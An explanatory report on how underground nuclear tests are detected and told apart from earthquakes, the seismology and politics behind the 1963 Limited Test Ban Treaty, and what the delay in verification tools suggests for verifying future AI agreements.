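# Verification that arrives too late: underground nuclear test detection and its lessons for AI governance

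## What is verification for, and what does it mean for it to come too late?

In arms control, verification is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. Governments have looked for workable ways to do this for almost as long as nuclear weapons have existed. In November 1945, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States called for "effective enforceable safeguards" against the destructive use of atomic energy, but they did not propose how to enforce them (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Governments later used inspectors, satellites and seismometers, but the instruments for detecting underground nuclear tests became good enough only after governments had settled for a weaker agreement.

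From 1958 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom tried to agree on a treaty against all nuclear explosions. They ended with one that left underground tests legal, in part because seismology, the study of waves travelling through the Earth, seemed inadequate for verifying a ban on them. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the capability the US had wanted in 1963. The delay was perhaps five years. In the three decades after the failed talks, six states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

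The episode matters to people who want international limits on AI, because they are asking for agreements that nobody can yet check well. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, but AI has no comparable method for catching harmful outcomes in advance.

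### Why a state wants evidence before it accepts a limit

Two rival nuclear powers, A and B, can each stop testing or continue in secret. The numbers below are invented and show how much each outcome is worth to them, with A's payoff first.

| | B refrains | B tests |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A tests | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides like mutual restraint best. A's worst outcome is the top right corner, where A has stopped testing and B has not. Suppose A thinks B will refrain with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to A, and testing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. At 60% confidence A keeps testing, and B reasons the same way, so both keep testing even though both want a ban. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

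Now add a monitoring system that catches a secret test with probability *d*, and suppose that when it does, the cheated side resumes testing at once, so that both end up at 2. The trust A needs falls to 2(1 − *d*)/(3 − *d*). If the system catches half of all secret tests, A needs 40% confidence in B. If it catches 90%, A needs a little under 10%. The purpose of verification is to substitute for trust that the rivals lack, and a system can do that even if it misses some tests.

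The situation is worse if cheating on an honest partner is worth 5 instead of 3, which is more than the 4 from mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring no amount of trust makes restraint A's best choice. With monitoring, cheating on an honest partner is worth 5 − 3*d*, which drops below 4 once *d*, the chance of getting caught, passes one third. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assumes that states without effective monitoring face one of these two games. He adds that weak monitoring also gives an honest state a reason to cheat pre-emptively, because it expects the other side to cheat.

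The arithmetic leaves out two things that mattered a great deal in practice. A state may learn of a violation only after its rival has gained a decisive lead, which is too late, and gathering evidence can expose the inspected state's secrets. Richards and Zavales write that in the mid-1950s, Western governments wanted controls in place before signing because they thought the closed Soviet society could hide tests and pull ahead. The Soviet government replied that inspections without a prior treaty commitment would help American spies.

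Paul Scharre argues in *Army of None* (2018), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, that some bans succeed without inspectors because mutual restraint requires transparency, and some weapons are hard to hide. This fits the example above, since for a conspicuous weapon *d* is high from the start without extra effort. Open-air nuclear tests were conspicuous, but small tests deep underground were easier to hide, so states had to build the transparency themselves.

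### The terms, and the three treaties

Monitoring means collecting evidence of what a state or company is doing, through sensors, records or inspectors. Verification means judging from that evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement, to a standard the other parties accept. The distinction matters because two governments can look at the same instrument and disagree about whether its evidence is good enough. In 1958 the head of the British delegation at Geneva proposed a seismic network that he expected to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. (A kiloton, the unit of a bomb's yield, is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.) No seismologist can settle whether 90% is enough or whether 5 kilotons is small enough. Richards and Zavales see this as a problem that has persisted in test-ban debates ever since, because governments ask technical experts whether a capability is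 acceptable when that is ultimately a political question.

Detection is noticing that an event took place, while identification is deciding what the event was. In September 1957 the United States conducted RAINIER, a 1.7-kiloton test and the first underground nuclear explosion whose radioactive products were fully contained. Roughly ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves of comparable size. A station that records such a wave has detected an event, but its operators still do not know whether anyone has broken a treaty. One way to find out is on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the suspicious location. The alternative is to rely on what diplomats call national technical means, the monitoring a state can do on its own with satellites and distant instruments.

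Proliferation also has two senses. Horizontal proliferation is the spread of weapons to new states. John F. Kennedy was describing this kind in 1960 when he cited indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capacity by 1964. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Vertical proliferation is the further development of weapons by states that already have them, and most of the 1,500 underground tests contributed to it. A test ban might slow one kind and hardly affect the other, so any claim that a ban would have reduced proliferation should specify which kind.

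Three treaties recur throughout this report. The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground tests as long as the radioactive debris stays within the testing country's territory. It has no special verification provisions because the parties considered national technical means sufficient, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, forbids its non-nuclear members to acquire nuclear weapons and requires them to accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting of nuclear material. It lets five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and does not forbid them to test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, including underground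 ones, and provides for on-site inspections and an international network of about 300 sensor stations. It is still not in force. The United States signed it in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

### Four dates

Whether a verification tool is late depends on when policy needs it and when it is ready. A tool can count as ready when trials demonstrate that it works to a stated level, when it is deployed and people are reading the instruments, or when the governments concerned accept that its evidence is good enough to support an agreement. Policy needs the tool during a policy window, a period in which the necessary governments would sign if they could check, and the date that matters is when that window closes. The lag is the time from the need to the day the tool is good enough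 to rely on, so its length depends on whether one counts to demonstration, deployment or acceptance.

Verification of underground tests was needed from 1958, and the window for a ban on them closed, at least for a time, in the summer of 1963. Richards and Zavales date the demonstration of verification to within about five years after that. The worldwide network that the Geneva experts had recommended was never deployed. The current network, the International Monitoring System, was created under the 1996 treaty, more than thirty years after the need arose.

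The date of acceptance is the hardest to establish. In 1974, a seismologist joined the US team negotiating a partial limit on underground tests. He recalls in the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* that two people then controlled virtually all the information on how to estimate Soviet yields from seismic readings, and that both seemed to him determined to prevent a comprehensive ban. He had a side in the dispute and is speaking from memory, but his account does show how a method can work for years before the people who matter agree that it works.

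The dates can arrive out of order. In August 1958, experts from East and West jointly endorsed a monitoring network when all the data on underground nuclear explosions came from RAINIER. The network thus gained a form of acceptance before it had been demonstrated. That acceptance did not last, because within months the American delegation was reporting new data and new methods of evasion that undercut the experts' findings. A tool can also become obsolete after passing every date. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) warns that treaties lock in verification methods, which fast-moving technology may then make obsolete.

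Richards and Zavales estimate that the network experts advocated in 1958–60, if built, would have been about ten times more capable than what the United States was asking for in 1963. If that is right, a good part of the lag came from missing data and unbuilt stations, and less of it from the limits of seismology as a science, so governments had some control over how late the tool would be.

### Two neighbouring ideas

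This lag differs from the "pacing problem", the complaint that law moves more slowly than the technology it regulates. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert popularised the phrase with their edited volume *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* applies the same worry to AI, arguing that decades used to pass between a breakthrough and its widespread use, whereas advances in AI take months. In 1958–63, Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan all apparently favoured a comprehensive test ban and made numerous proposals for one, but the means of checking compliance lagged behind.

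In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma now named after him. Early in the life of a technology, society can still change its course easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Unlike regulators in that early phase, the negotiators at Geneva already knew a great deal about the harm. Fallout from the 15-megaton American BRAVO test in 1954 had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, and physicians were warning of genetic damage worldwide. The negotiators lacked a much narrower piece of knowledge, which was whether a given tremor in Soviet territory was a bomb.

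These problems have different remedies. Faster legislatures would ease the pacing problem, and technologies that stay easy to reverse would ease Collingridge's dilemma. Reducing a verification lag requires earlier spending on instruments and field trials, before there is a treaty to verify. The problems can still compound one another. If a verification tool arrives five years late, a weapons programme may have become entrenched in the meantime.

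### The claim, strong and weak

The strong form of the thesis is that the delay prevented a full test ban and so contributed to proliferation. Its most widely seen statement is a film, Veritasium's *How An Algorithm Could Have Stopped The Nuclear Arms Race* (2022), by the science presenter Derek Muller and his co-writer Felicity Nelson. The algorithm is the fast Fourier transform, which quickly works out which frequencies make up a signal. For a recording of *N* samples, the direct method takes about *N*² multiplications, and the fast one takes on the order of *N* log₂ *N*. According to the film, a 1960s computer would have needed more than three years to process a million samples with the direct method, but 35 minutes with the fast one. James Cooley and John Tukey published the method in 1965, two years after the LTBT.

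The transcript of *The Most Important Algorithm Of All Time* contains, almost word for word, the thesis that governments could have reached a comprehensive ban and stopped the arms race before it got going if scientists in the early 1960s had been confident that they could detect underground tests from afar. Muller asks Richard Garwin, a physicist who had been in the American delegation at Geneva, about this. Garwin calls it "a good story" and says of discovering the algorithm earlier, "It would've helped and it might have turned the tide." His claim is much weaker than the film's. The film also emphasizes a single algorithm, while Richards and Zavales credit a broad effort in instruments and research that both superpowers began around 1960.

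The strong form of the claim requires that better monitoring would have led to a signed treaty, that the parties would have kept to it, and that the ban would have held back the weapons. The film is mainly about the superpowers' own build-up (vertical proliferation), so extending the claim to new nuclear states takes a separate argument. *Forensic Seismology and Nuclear Test Bans*, a specialist history, leaves it to others to decide whether the early 1960s were a missed opportunity. It finds political will in Washington and London, but argues that any treaty of that date would have had to rest on mutual trust, because the available verification would have been weak and in constant need of revision.

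The weak form is only that the delay reduced what the tool could achieve. This can be true even if a full ban was never possible in 1963. Richards and Zavales come closest to this view. They hold that the perceived inadequacy of seismology "helped strongly to prevent" a comprehensive treaty, and that the LTBT did not constrain weapons development by the superpowers. On this view, seismology was still useful after 1963, but it had to be used while underground testing was legal and routine.

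Writers on AI governance tend to tell this history as one in which technology made treaties possible. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, a 2026 podcast conversation, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress says seismic monitoring allowed the CTBT to happen. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security concludes that the tools should be ready before governments agree on what to govern. The host, Tristan Harris, goes further and says that nuclear non-proliferation came about "largely because of technology".

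The dates don't fit this argument well. If seismologists could meet the American standard by the late 1960s, something besides working instruments must have been missing, because the CTBT came nearly thirty years later. The NPT poses the opposite problem for Harris, since states concluded it without good tools. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the early treaty as lacking effective verification. Baker's position is more modest and easier to defend. He wants states to build an initial, incomplete verification system for AI chips, with the authority to close its gaps quickly "if and when the political will arises". That advice does not depend on whether a treaty was lost in 1963, only on the possibility that political will appears before engineers have had time to prepare.

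## How can an underground nuclear test be told from an earthquake?

A seismometer records how the ground moves at one spot. To conclude from that record that someone has exploded a nuclear device, analysts have to pick a signal out of the noise and match it with signals from the same event at other stations. Then they work out where the event was and how deep, decide what caused it and, if it was an explosion, estimate its yield. Between 1957 and 1963 seismologists and officials made mistakes, some of them large, at nearly every step.

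### The waves and the shadow zone

Earthquakes and underground explosions both send out several kinds of wave. The fastest is the P-wave (for *primus*), a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. The slower S-wave (*secundus*) shakes the rock at right angles to its direction of travel. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface. They oscillate at about one cycle every 20 seconds, far more slowly than P-waves recorded at a distance, which oscillate at between 0.5 and 5 cycles a second.

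Seismologists measure the size of an event by its magnitude, on a logarithmic scale where each extra unit means waves ten times as large. They can compute magnitude from body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior (body-wave magnitude, *m*b), or from surface waves (surface-wave magnitude, *M*s).

A layer hundreds of kilometres down in the upper mantle carries P-waves more slowly than the rock around it, which spreads them thinly over part of the surface. According to Richards and Zavales, P-waves are fairly strong out to about 1,000 km, weak or absent from about 1,000 to 2,000 km, and strong again beyond that. Seismologists call the weak band the shadow zone. Because of it, a country with no instruments on its rival's territory did best with stations more than 2,000 km away. The magnitude calculated for an explosion also depended on which stations were included in the average. In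 1959, American and Soviet scientists argued over whether to count shadow-zone readings of two Nevada tests, because those readings lowered the magnitudes.

### Detecting the event and finding where it was

Wind, surf and traffic keep the ground moving all the time, so a signal counts as a detection only if it stands out from this background. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no instrument more than 400 km away had picked up the RAINIER test. After scientists protested, it raised the maximum distance to 3,700 km, based on a recording from Alaska. But that recording contained many other wiggles of about the same size within the same 24 hours. An analyst who did not already know when the bomb had gone off would have had no reason to pick out the one from the test.

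One remedy is an array, a group of seismometers placed near each other whose recordings analysts add together. The signal is nearly the same at each instrument but the noise differs, so adding the recordings partly cancels the noise. Ideally, *N* instruments improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of the square root of *N*. In 1959 a US government panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended going from 10 instruments per station to 100, which would ideally improve the ratio by a factor of about three. Researchers soon found that lowering seismometers into deep boreholes improved the ratio by a factor of five or ten.

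The other remedy is to compare detections across stations. Analysts look for a single place and time of origin that would explain detections at several stations, and set aside those that do not fit. This is tedious with paper records and easy to get wrong when many earthquakes overlap. Computers now do most of it and pass only the hard cases to people, according to Scientific American's *Advances in Monitoring Nuclear Weapon Testing*.

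The gap between the arrival of the P-wave and the S-wave at a station gives the distance to the event. Suppose P-waves travel at 8 km per second and S-waves at half that speed. An event *d* kilometres away then produces a gap of *d*/4 − *d*/8 = *d*/8 seconds, so each second corresponds to 8 km. A two-minute gap puts the event about 960 km away. A single station can only place the event somewhere on a circle around itself, so locating it takes several stations.

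In August 1997 the American government publicly mistook an earthquake for a probable nuclear test. Satellite images had shown what looked like test preparations at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, and on 16 August seismometers recorded an event of magnitude 3.5. By coincidence, the event and the test site were almost the same distance from a monitoring station at Lahti in Finland, so the gap between the waves' arrival times there matched that of a Soviet test in 1990. Washington told Moscow that Russia had probably set off a nuclear explosion. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) shows that the event was an earthquake under the Kara Sea, more than 130 km from the site. Data from a second Finnish station, at Kevo, would have ruled out the test site, but American analysts had left it out.

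Locating an event also requires knowing how fast waves travel through the rock along their path. For GNOME, a 3-kiloton American explosion in New Mexico salt in December 1961, calculations that assumed uniform speeds put the source so far off that the real site fell outside a search area of 200 square kilometres. They also gave a depth of about 130 km for a device that was 350 metres down. To correct such errors, seismologists need events in the same region whose true positions they know. In 1961 they had none for most of the Soviet Union.

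### Ruling events out by depth and place

Depth and location are the simplest ways to tell a test from an earthquake, since most earthquakes happen where nobody can put a bomb. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report to the US Congress, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, puts the deepest nuclear explosion to that date at about 2.5 km. Almost no hole of any kind is deeper than 10 km. To allow a margin for error, the chapter treats an event as certainly an earthquake if it was, with high confidence, deeper than 15 km. A useful clue to depth is a second P-wave, which travels up and bounces off the surface before following the direct one. The longer the delay between the two, the deeper the source.

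Earthquakes under the sea are also easy to rule out as explosions, because an explosion in water makes a distinctive sound that underwater microphones can pick up from very far away. About 7,500 earthquakes a year reach *m*b 4.0 worldwide. Some 550 of them were in the Soviet Union, and two thirds of those were offshore, mostly along the Kurile-Kamchatka coast. That left about 183 a year on land to identify.

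In 1959, Soviet delegates proposed ruling out deep events as possible nuclear tests, and by August 1962 a Western draft treaty also accepted depth as proof of an earthquake. A later study by Lynn Sykes and colleagues found that 90% of all events at *m*b 4.5 and above were either deeper than 30 km or more than 25 km out to sea. To identify the other 10%, seismologists needed some difference between the seismic waves from explosions and those from earthquakes.

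Smaller earthquakes are much more common than larger ones. The chapter's counts come from the formula log *N* = 7.47 − 0.9*m*, where *N* is the number of earthquakes a year at or above magnitude *m*. Lowering *m* by one unit multiplies the number of earthquakes by about eight. A monitoring system that has to catch smaller bombs therefore has to detect weaker signals and rule out far more earthquakes.

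### First motion

An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing the surrounding rock in some directions and pulling it in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. One clear downward first movement rules out an explosion. Upward first movements at every station don't rule out an earthquake, since the stations might all lie in directions where it pushed.

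In 1958, the only method the experts at Geneva accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes was to check whether the first movement of the P-wave was up or down. But P-waves often grow gradually out of the noise, which hides the direction of the first movement. After new tests in Nevada that October, American seismologists concluded that the first movement had to be three times the size of the noise, not twice as they had earlier thought. A station's operator could also falsify the readings by switching a few wires to turn every "up" into a "down". Early in the 1960s, seismologists realised that the method was very unreliable for routine use.

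The direction of the first ground motion still plays a minor role in identifying seismic events. When mines collapsed in Germany in 1989 and in Russia and the United States in 1995, the standard method of the time wrongly indicated explosions. The recordings began with a trough, as expected when a roof falls in, which showed that the events were not explosions.

### Comparing body waves with surface waves

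The standard method, which had misclassified the mine collapses, compares *m*b, the magnitude measured from P-waves, with *M*s, the magnitude measured from surface waves. It works because an explosion is small and sudden, while in an earthquake a large surface of rock slips over seconds. A larger source produces longer waves, so when an earthquake and an explosion produce P-waves of equal size, the earthquake usually produces much larger surface waves.

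James Brune and colleagues at Columbia University's Lamont observatory compared the surface waves from more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times as large as the largest from explosions of comparable size. Their paper came out on 1 June 1963, eight weeks before negotiators in Moscow finished the text of the LTBT. Richards and Zavales consider this the key method of identification, but say it was discovered too late to affect the talks.

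Evidence that the method worked elsewhere came a few years later. In 1966 Robert Liebermann and colleagues published an analysis of an American underground test in the Aleutian Islands. The test had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would have had one of about 6.1. Because the scale is logarithmic, the test's surface waves were about 160 times smaller, a much wider gap than usual. The next year Liebermann and Paul Pomeroy used the method on two events in southern Algeria and correctly identified them as nuclear explosions.

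With a new worldwide network of standard seismographs, analysts could apply the comparison routinely down to *m*b 4.5. By 1971 seismologists had used Nevada data to show that it held to below *m*b 4. The average gap there was 0.8 units, a factor of about six. It did not close for smaller events, which implies that better instruments could extend the method to even lower magnitudes.

Analysts cannot compute the ratio of surface-wave to body-wave magnitude for a small explosion, because its surface waves are too weak to distinguish from background noise. The surface waves from the 1997 Kara Sea earthquake were also too small to measure reliably, so analysts had to identify it another way.

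### Comparing P-waves with S-waves

In 1962 the Harvard seismologist Don Leet, an expert on quarry blasting, proposed identifying nuclear tests by a "lonesome P", a strong P-wave with no visible S-wave. He had noticed that nuclear explosions often produced this pattern, whereas in earthquakes the S-wave is usually the stronger. Theory seemed to support him, because a perfectly symmetrical push creates no shearing waves. But real explosions are not perfectly symmetrical, and many did produce S-waves. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter describes a similar disappointment with other shearing waves, after which seismologists gave little weight to purely theoretical methods until they had tested them on real events.

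The idea became useful in the 1990s, once seismologists measured the ratio of P to S waves close to the source and at high frequencies, instead of looking for a missing S wave. Within roughly 1,600 km, instruments can record waves above five cycles a second, and at those frequencies the ratio distinguishes explosions from earthquakes well. In the Kara Sea case, both the ratio and a small aftershock pointed to an earthquake. Scientific American also credits nearby stations with identifying North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield below one kiloton. The method requires stations in or near the country under suspicion.

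None of these comparisons can separate a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size, since both are small, sudden pushes. Large mining blasts are usually easier to tell from a nuclear test, because mining companies normally split them into a hundred or more small charges fired in quick succession. This weakens the waves and makes them look more like those of a small earthquake. Final proof that a single sharp explosion was nuclear has to come from radioactive material. After the 2006 test, a monitoring station in Canada detected some that had crossed the Pacific.

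### From magnitude to yield

Once analysts are sure that an event was a nuclear explosion, they estimate its yield *Y* in kilotons from its seismic magnitude *m*, using a formula of the form *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*. Here *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and *b* sets how quickly magnitude rises with yield. Analysts find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to explosions of known yield. Different lines can give very different yields for the same magnitude, including 4.75, the threshold that the United States proposed for a partial ban in 1960.

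| Relation | log *Y* at magnitude 4.75 | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Used in 1959: *m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y* | 0.85 ÷ 0.667 = 1.28 | about 19 kt |
| Nevada, wet tuff (reported 1981): *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | 0.83 ÷ 0.81 = 1.02 | about 10 kt |
| Semipalatinsk (reported 1992): *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40 | about 2.5 kt |

The 1959 figure differs from the later Nevada figure because of a calibration error. The two lines start at nearly the same place but have different slopes, and in 1959 there was very little data to fit a slope to. Of the eight underground explosions in the Nevada series of October 1958, only two, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave usable seismic data.

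The difference between Nevada and Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, comes from geology. Less than 1% of an explosion's energy goes into waves that travel long distances, and the rock around the device has a large effect on that share. In the early 1960s American scientists found that a test in loose, sandy alluvium gave a signal one seventh the size of one in tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash, and one fourteenth the size of one in granite. The path also matters, because some regions of the Earth absorb much of a wave's energy while others, including most of Russia, transmit it efficiently. The GNOME test, conducted in salt in 1961, was the first clear sign of these effects. American scientists had expected salt to give a weaker signal than tuff, but the 3-kiloton shot produced clearly larger waves than a 5-kiloton shot in tuff had.

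Applying a Nevada-based line to Soviet territory made monitoring look harder than it was. A 5-kiloton test has a magnitude of 4.37 on the 1959 relation and 4.97 on the Semipalatinsk relation. By the formula for earthquake numbers given above, the lower magnitude alone means about three and a half times as many earthquakes to tell apart from such a test.

Yield estimates are still hard to calibrate at unfamiliar sites. In May 1998 India announced that it had simultaneously set off three devices with yields of 43, 12 and 0.2 kilotons. The seismic magnitude was at most 5.2, and van der Vink and colleagues estimate from this a total yield of about 12 kilotons, with a possible range of 5 to 25. Even the Nevada relation, which gives a higher yield for the same magnitude, gives only about 38. The seismic evidence could cast serious doubt on India's total of 55 kilotons, but it could not provide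 an exact figure.

### Decoupling

The methods above assume that the tester does not try to hide the test. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, pointed out a way to hide one. In an ordinary test the device is tamped, meaning packed tightly into the rock, and the blast melts and crushes the rock around it. If the device explodes in the middle of a large cavity instead, most of the energy heats the gas inside. The push on the cavity wall is much gentler, so the wall springs back and the seismic waves are weaker. This is called decoupling, and the decoupling factor is how many times smaller it makes the waves.

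By Latter's criterion, the cavity has to be big enough that the pressure on its wall stays below half the pressure from the weight of the rock above. At a depth of 900 metres, in rock 2.2 times as dense as water, the rock above exerts about 190 atmospheres, so the limit is about 95. The pressure on the wall depends on the explosion's energy divided by the cavity's volume, so a bomb with twice the yield needs twice the volume.

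| Year | Basis | Factor | Reduction in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Latter's theory | up to 300 | 2.5 |
| 1959 | Berkner Panel's judgement | about 10 | roughly 0.7 to 1 |
| 1963 | Carl Romney, testimony to Congress | 200 | 2.3 |
| 1966 | Sterling, measured, 0.38 kt in salt | about 72 | 1.9 |
| 1976 | Azgir, measured, 8–10 kt in salt | 12 to 15 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, an early paper on the theory, reaches about 300 by comparing a calculated explosion in a salt cavity with the RAINIER recording in tuff, so part of the factor comes from the difference in rock. The Berkner Panel's figure referred to apparent yield, not the size of the waves, so its entry in the last column is a range. Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, still gave a figure close to Latter's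 in March 1963, although chemical explosions in salt cavities had by then pointed to a factor below 300.

No one measured how much a cavity muffles the seismic signal of a nuclear explosion until 1966, three years after the treaty. American scientists had already fired SALMON, a tamped 5.3-kiloton device, in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi, leaving a cavity about 17 metres in radius. In 1966 they exploded STERLING, a 0.38-kiloton device, inside it. A calculation made just before the shot predicted that the cavity would reduce the signal by a factor of about 125. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives the measured factor as about 72, and cites a later analysis which concluded that a larger cavity would not have raised it much above 70.

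The figure of 70, often quoted as if it applied to any bomb, comes from STERLING, which was very small. The only larger example reduced the seismic signal much less. In 1976 Soviet scientists exploded 8 to 10 kilotons at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, in a cavity 74 metres across left by a 64-kiloton blast. The cavity was too small for full decoupling, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the event. The National Research Council says that computer models fitted to STERLING predict a factor of 50 to 65 for this shot, about four times what distant stations observed. But *Seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosions in salt*, a simulation study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, claims good agreement with both the American and the Soviet pairs of explosions. With so few explosions to test the models against, a would-be cheat could not be sure which assessment to believe.

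Decoupling is also less effective at high frequencies. For a 10-kiloton explosion, calculations suggest it shrinks low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70, but waves at 10 cycles a second by a factor of only about 15. Nearby stations, which made the P-to-S ratio useful, record these high-frequency waves well, so they also make the best-known way of cheating less effective.

Decoupling also requires a large cavity. Fully decoupling a 5-kiloton explosion in salt at 900 metres takes a sphere about 73 metres across, or some 200,000 cubic metres. The cheapest way to make one is to dissolve the salt, which takes about seven times that volume of fresh water and produces brine that the tester must dispose of. In hard rock, excavation is more difficult, cracks can let radioactive gas escape, and trials with chemical explosives have reduced the seismic signal by a factor of only about 20 to 40.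 The Council's seismologists conclude that secret decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons are not credible for the countries of concern to the United States, though they accept that experts have disagreed strongly about this for 50 years. Their case looks strong for yields of several kilotons but weaker below one kiloton, where the cavity is smaller and the signal may be very faint.

The current dispute is about one such faint event. On 22 June 2020 a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 disturbance from the direction of Lop Nur, China's test site, about 720 km away. American officials say it was a nuclear test and that China used decoupling to hide it. China denies this. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, found the wave ratios consistent with an explosion.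 But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and he thinks a natural event is still possible. The organisation that runs the monitoring network reported two very small events 12 seconds apart and said it could not determine their cause with confidence from those data alone.

For comparison, the National Research Council calculates that fully decoupled tests of 1 and 10 kilotons in the Azgir salt would have magnitudes of 2.4 and 3.4. Lop Nur has no thick salt, so a hidden test there would have needed a cavity in harder rock, and nobody has measured a nuclear test in such a cavity. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its detection of decoupled explosions, as The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reports. The Energy Department plans to use the data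 to check its models and refine its detection algorithms.

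## Why did the 1963 test ban leave out underground tests?

American officials would not sign a ban on underground tests unless inspectors could visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government would not allow as many visits as the Americans wanted. *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (1968), the agency's official history, gives this as the reason a full ban was impossible in 1963. The Americans wanted visits because they expected that seismologists would not be able to tell whether some tremors were earthquakes or bombs. Their estimate of the number of such tremors rose steeply and then fell between 1958 and 1963, and the treaty proposals changed with it.

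### One explosion to go on

The worry about fallout that had made a test ban popular also led to the underground RAINIER test of September 1957. Gerald Johnson, who ran the test programme of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalled that in 1956 his teams had waited up to three weeks for winds that would carry fallout away safely. Testing underground removed the delay, but negotiators now had to deal with a kind of test much harder to monitor than any in the open air.

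At disarmament talks in London in 1957, the Soviet Union unexpectedly agreed to accept control posts on its territory before a ban was signed, and to a British suggestion that technical groups study how to monitor one. The launch of Sputnik that October led Eisenhower to set up a science advisory committee, several of whose members doubted the case for unlimited testing. One of them, the physicist Hans Bethe, chaired a panel on whether a ban could be monitored. In April 1958 the panel reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, backed by mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. RAINIER was the only underground nuclear explosion whose signals the panel had, as Richards and Zavales point out. Edward Teller, the physicist who led the opposition to a ban, objected that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion.

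On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop if the United States and Britain did too. Eisenhower dismissed this as a gimmick but proposed a meeting of technical experts. Khrushchev at first refused, saying that ending tests was a political matter, not a scientific one. Eisenhower then called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow and the experts would only work out the details, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The United States sent three scientists, with three fairly junior diplomats to observe. The Soviet delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, a very senior Foreign Ministry official.

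### The Conference of Experts, July and August 1958

The experts met in Geneva on 1 July. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and under water, but not on how to detect them underground. The Soviet scientists thought that theory and records of TNT explosions would show what a network could do. The Americans replied that even the RAINIER readings were too inconsistent to extrapolate from. Each of the three delegations had a different network in mind.

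| Design | Stations | Underground events identified |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet (Yevgeni Fedorov) | 100 to 110 posts, spaced to pick up the sound of atmospheric tests, plus existing earthquake stations | By the Western estimate for existing stations: 5% at 1 kt and above, 50% at 5 kt, 90% at 20 kt |
| American (Richard Latter and Harold Brown) | about 650 | 90% at 1 kt and above |
| British (William Penney) | 160 to 170 on land, plus 10 ships | 90% at 5 kt and above, few at 1 kt |

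The American number was high because Latter and Brown required five separate stations to record the direction of the first ground motion, which called for a very dense network for small events. They presented the plan as a study, not a formal proposal, and Fedorov made clear that the Soviet Union would not accept it. Penney's plan needed only about a quarter as many posts, each with an array of about ten seismometers, because it was designed to detect explosions five times larger.

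On 21 August the experts recommended a system based on Penney's. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, they expected the network to identify 90% or more of five-kiloton disturbances and locate them to within about five miles. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which Soviet scientists estimated at 20 events a year and the Americans at 100.

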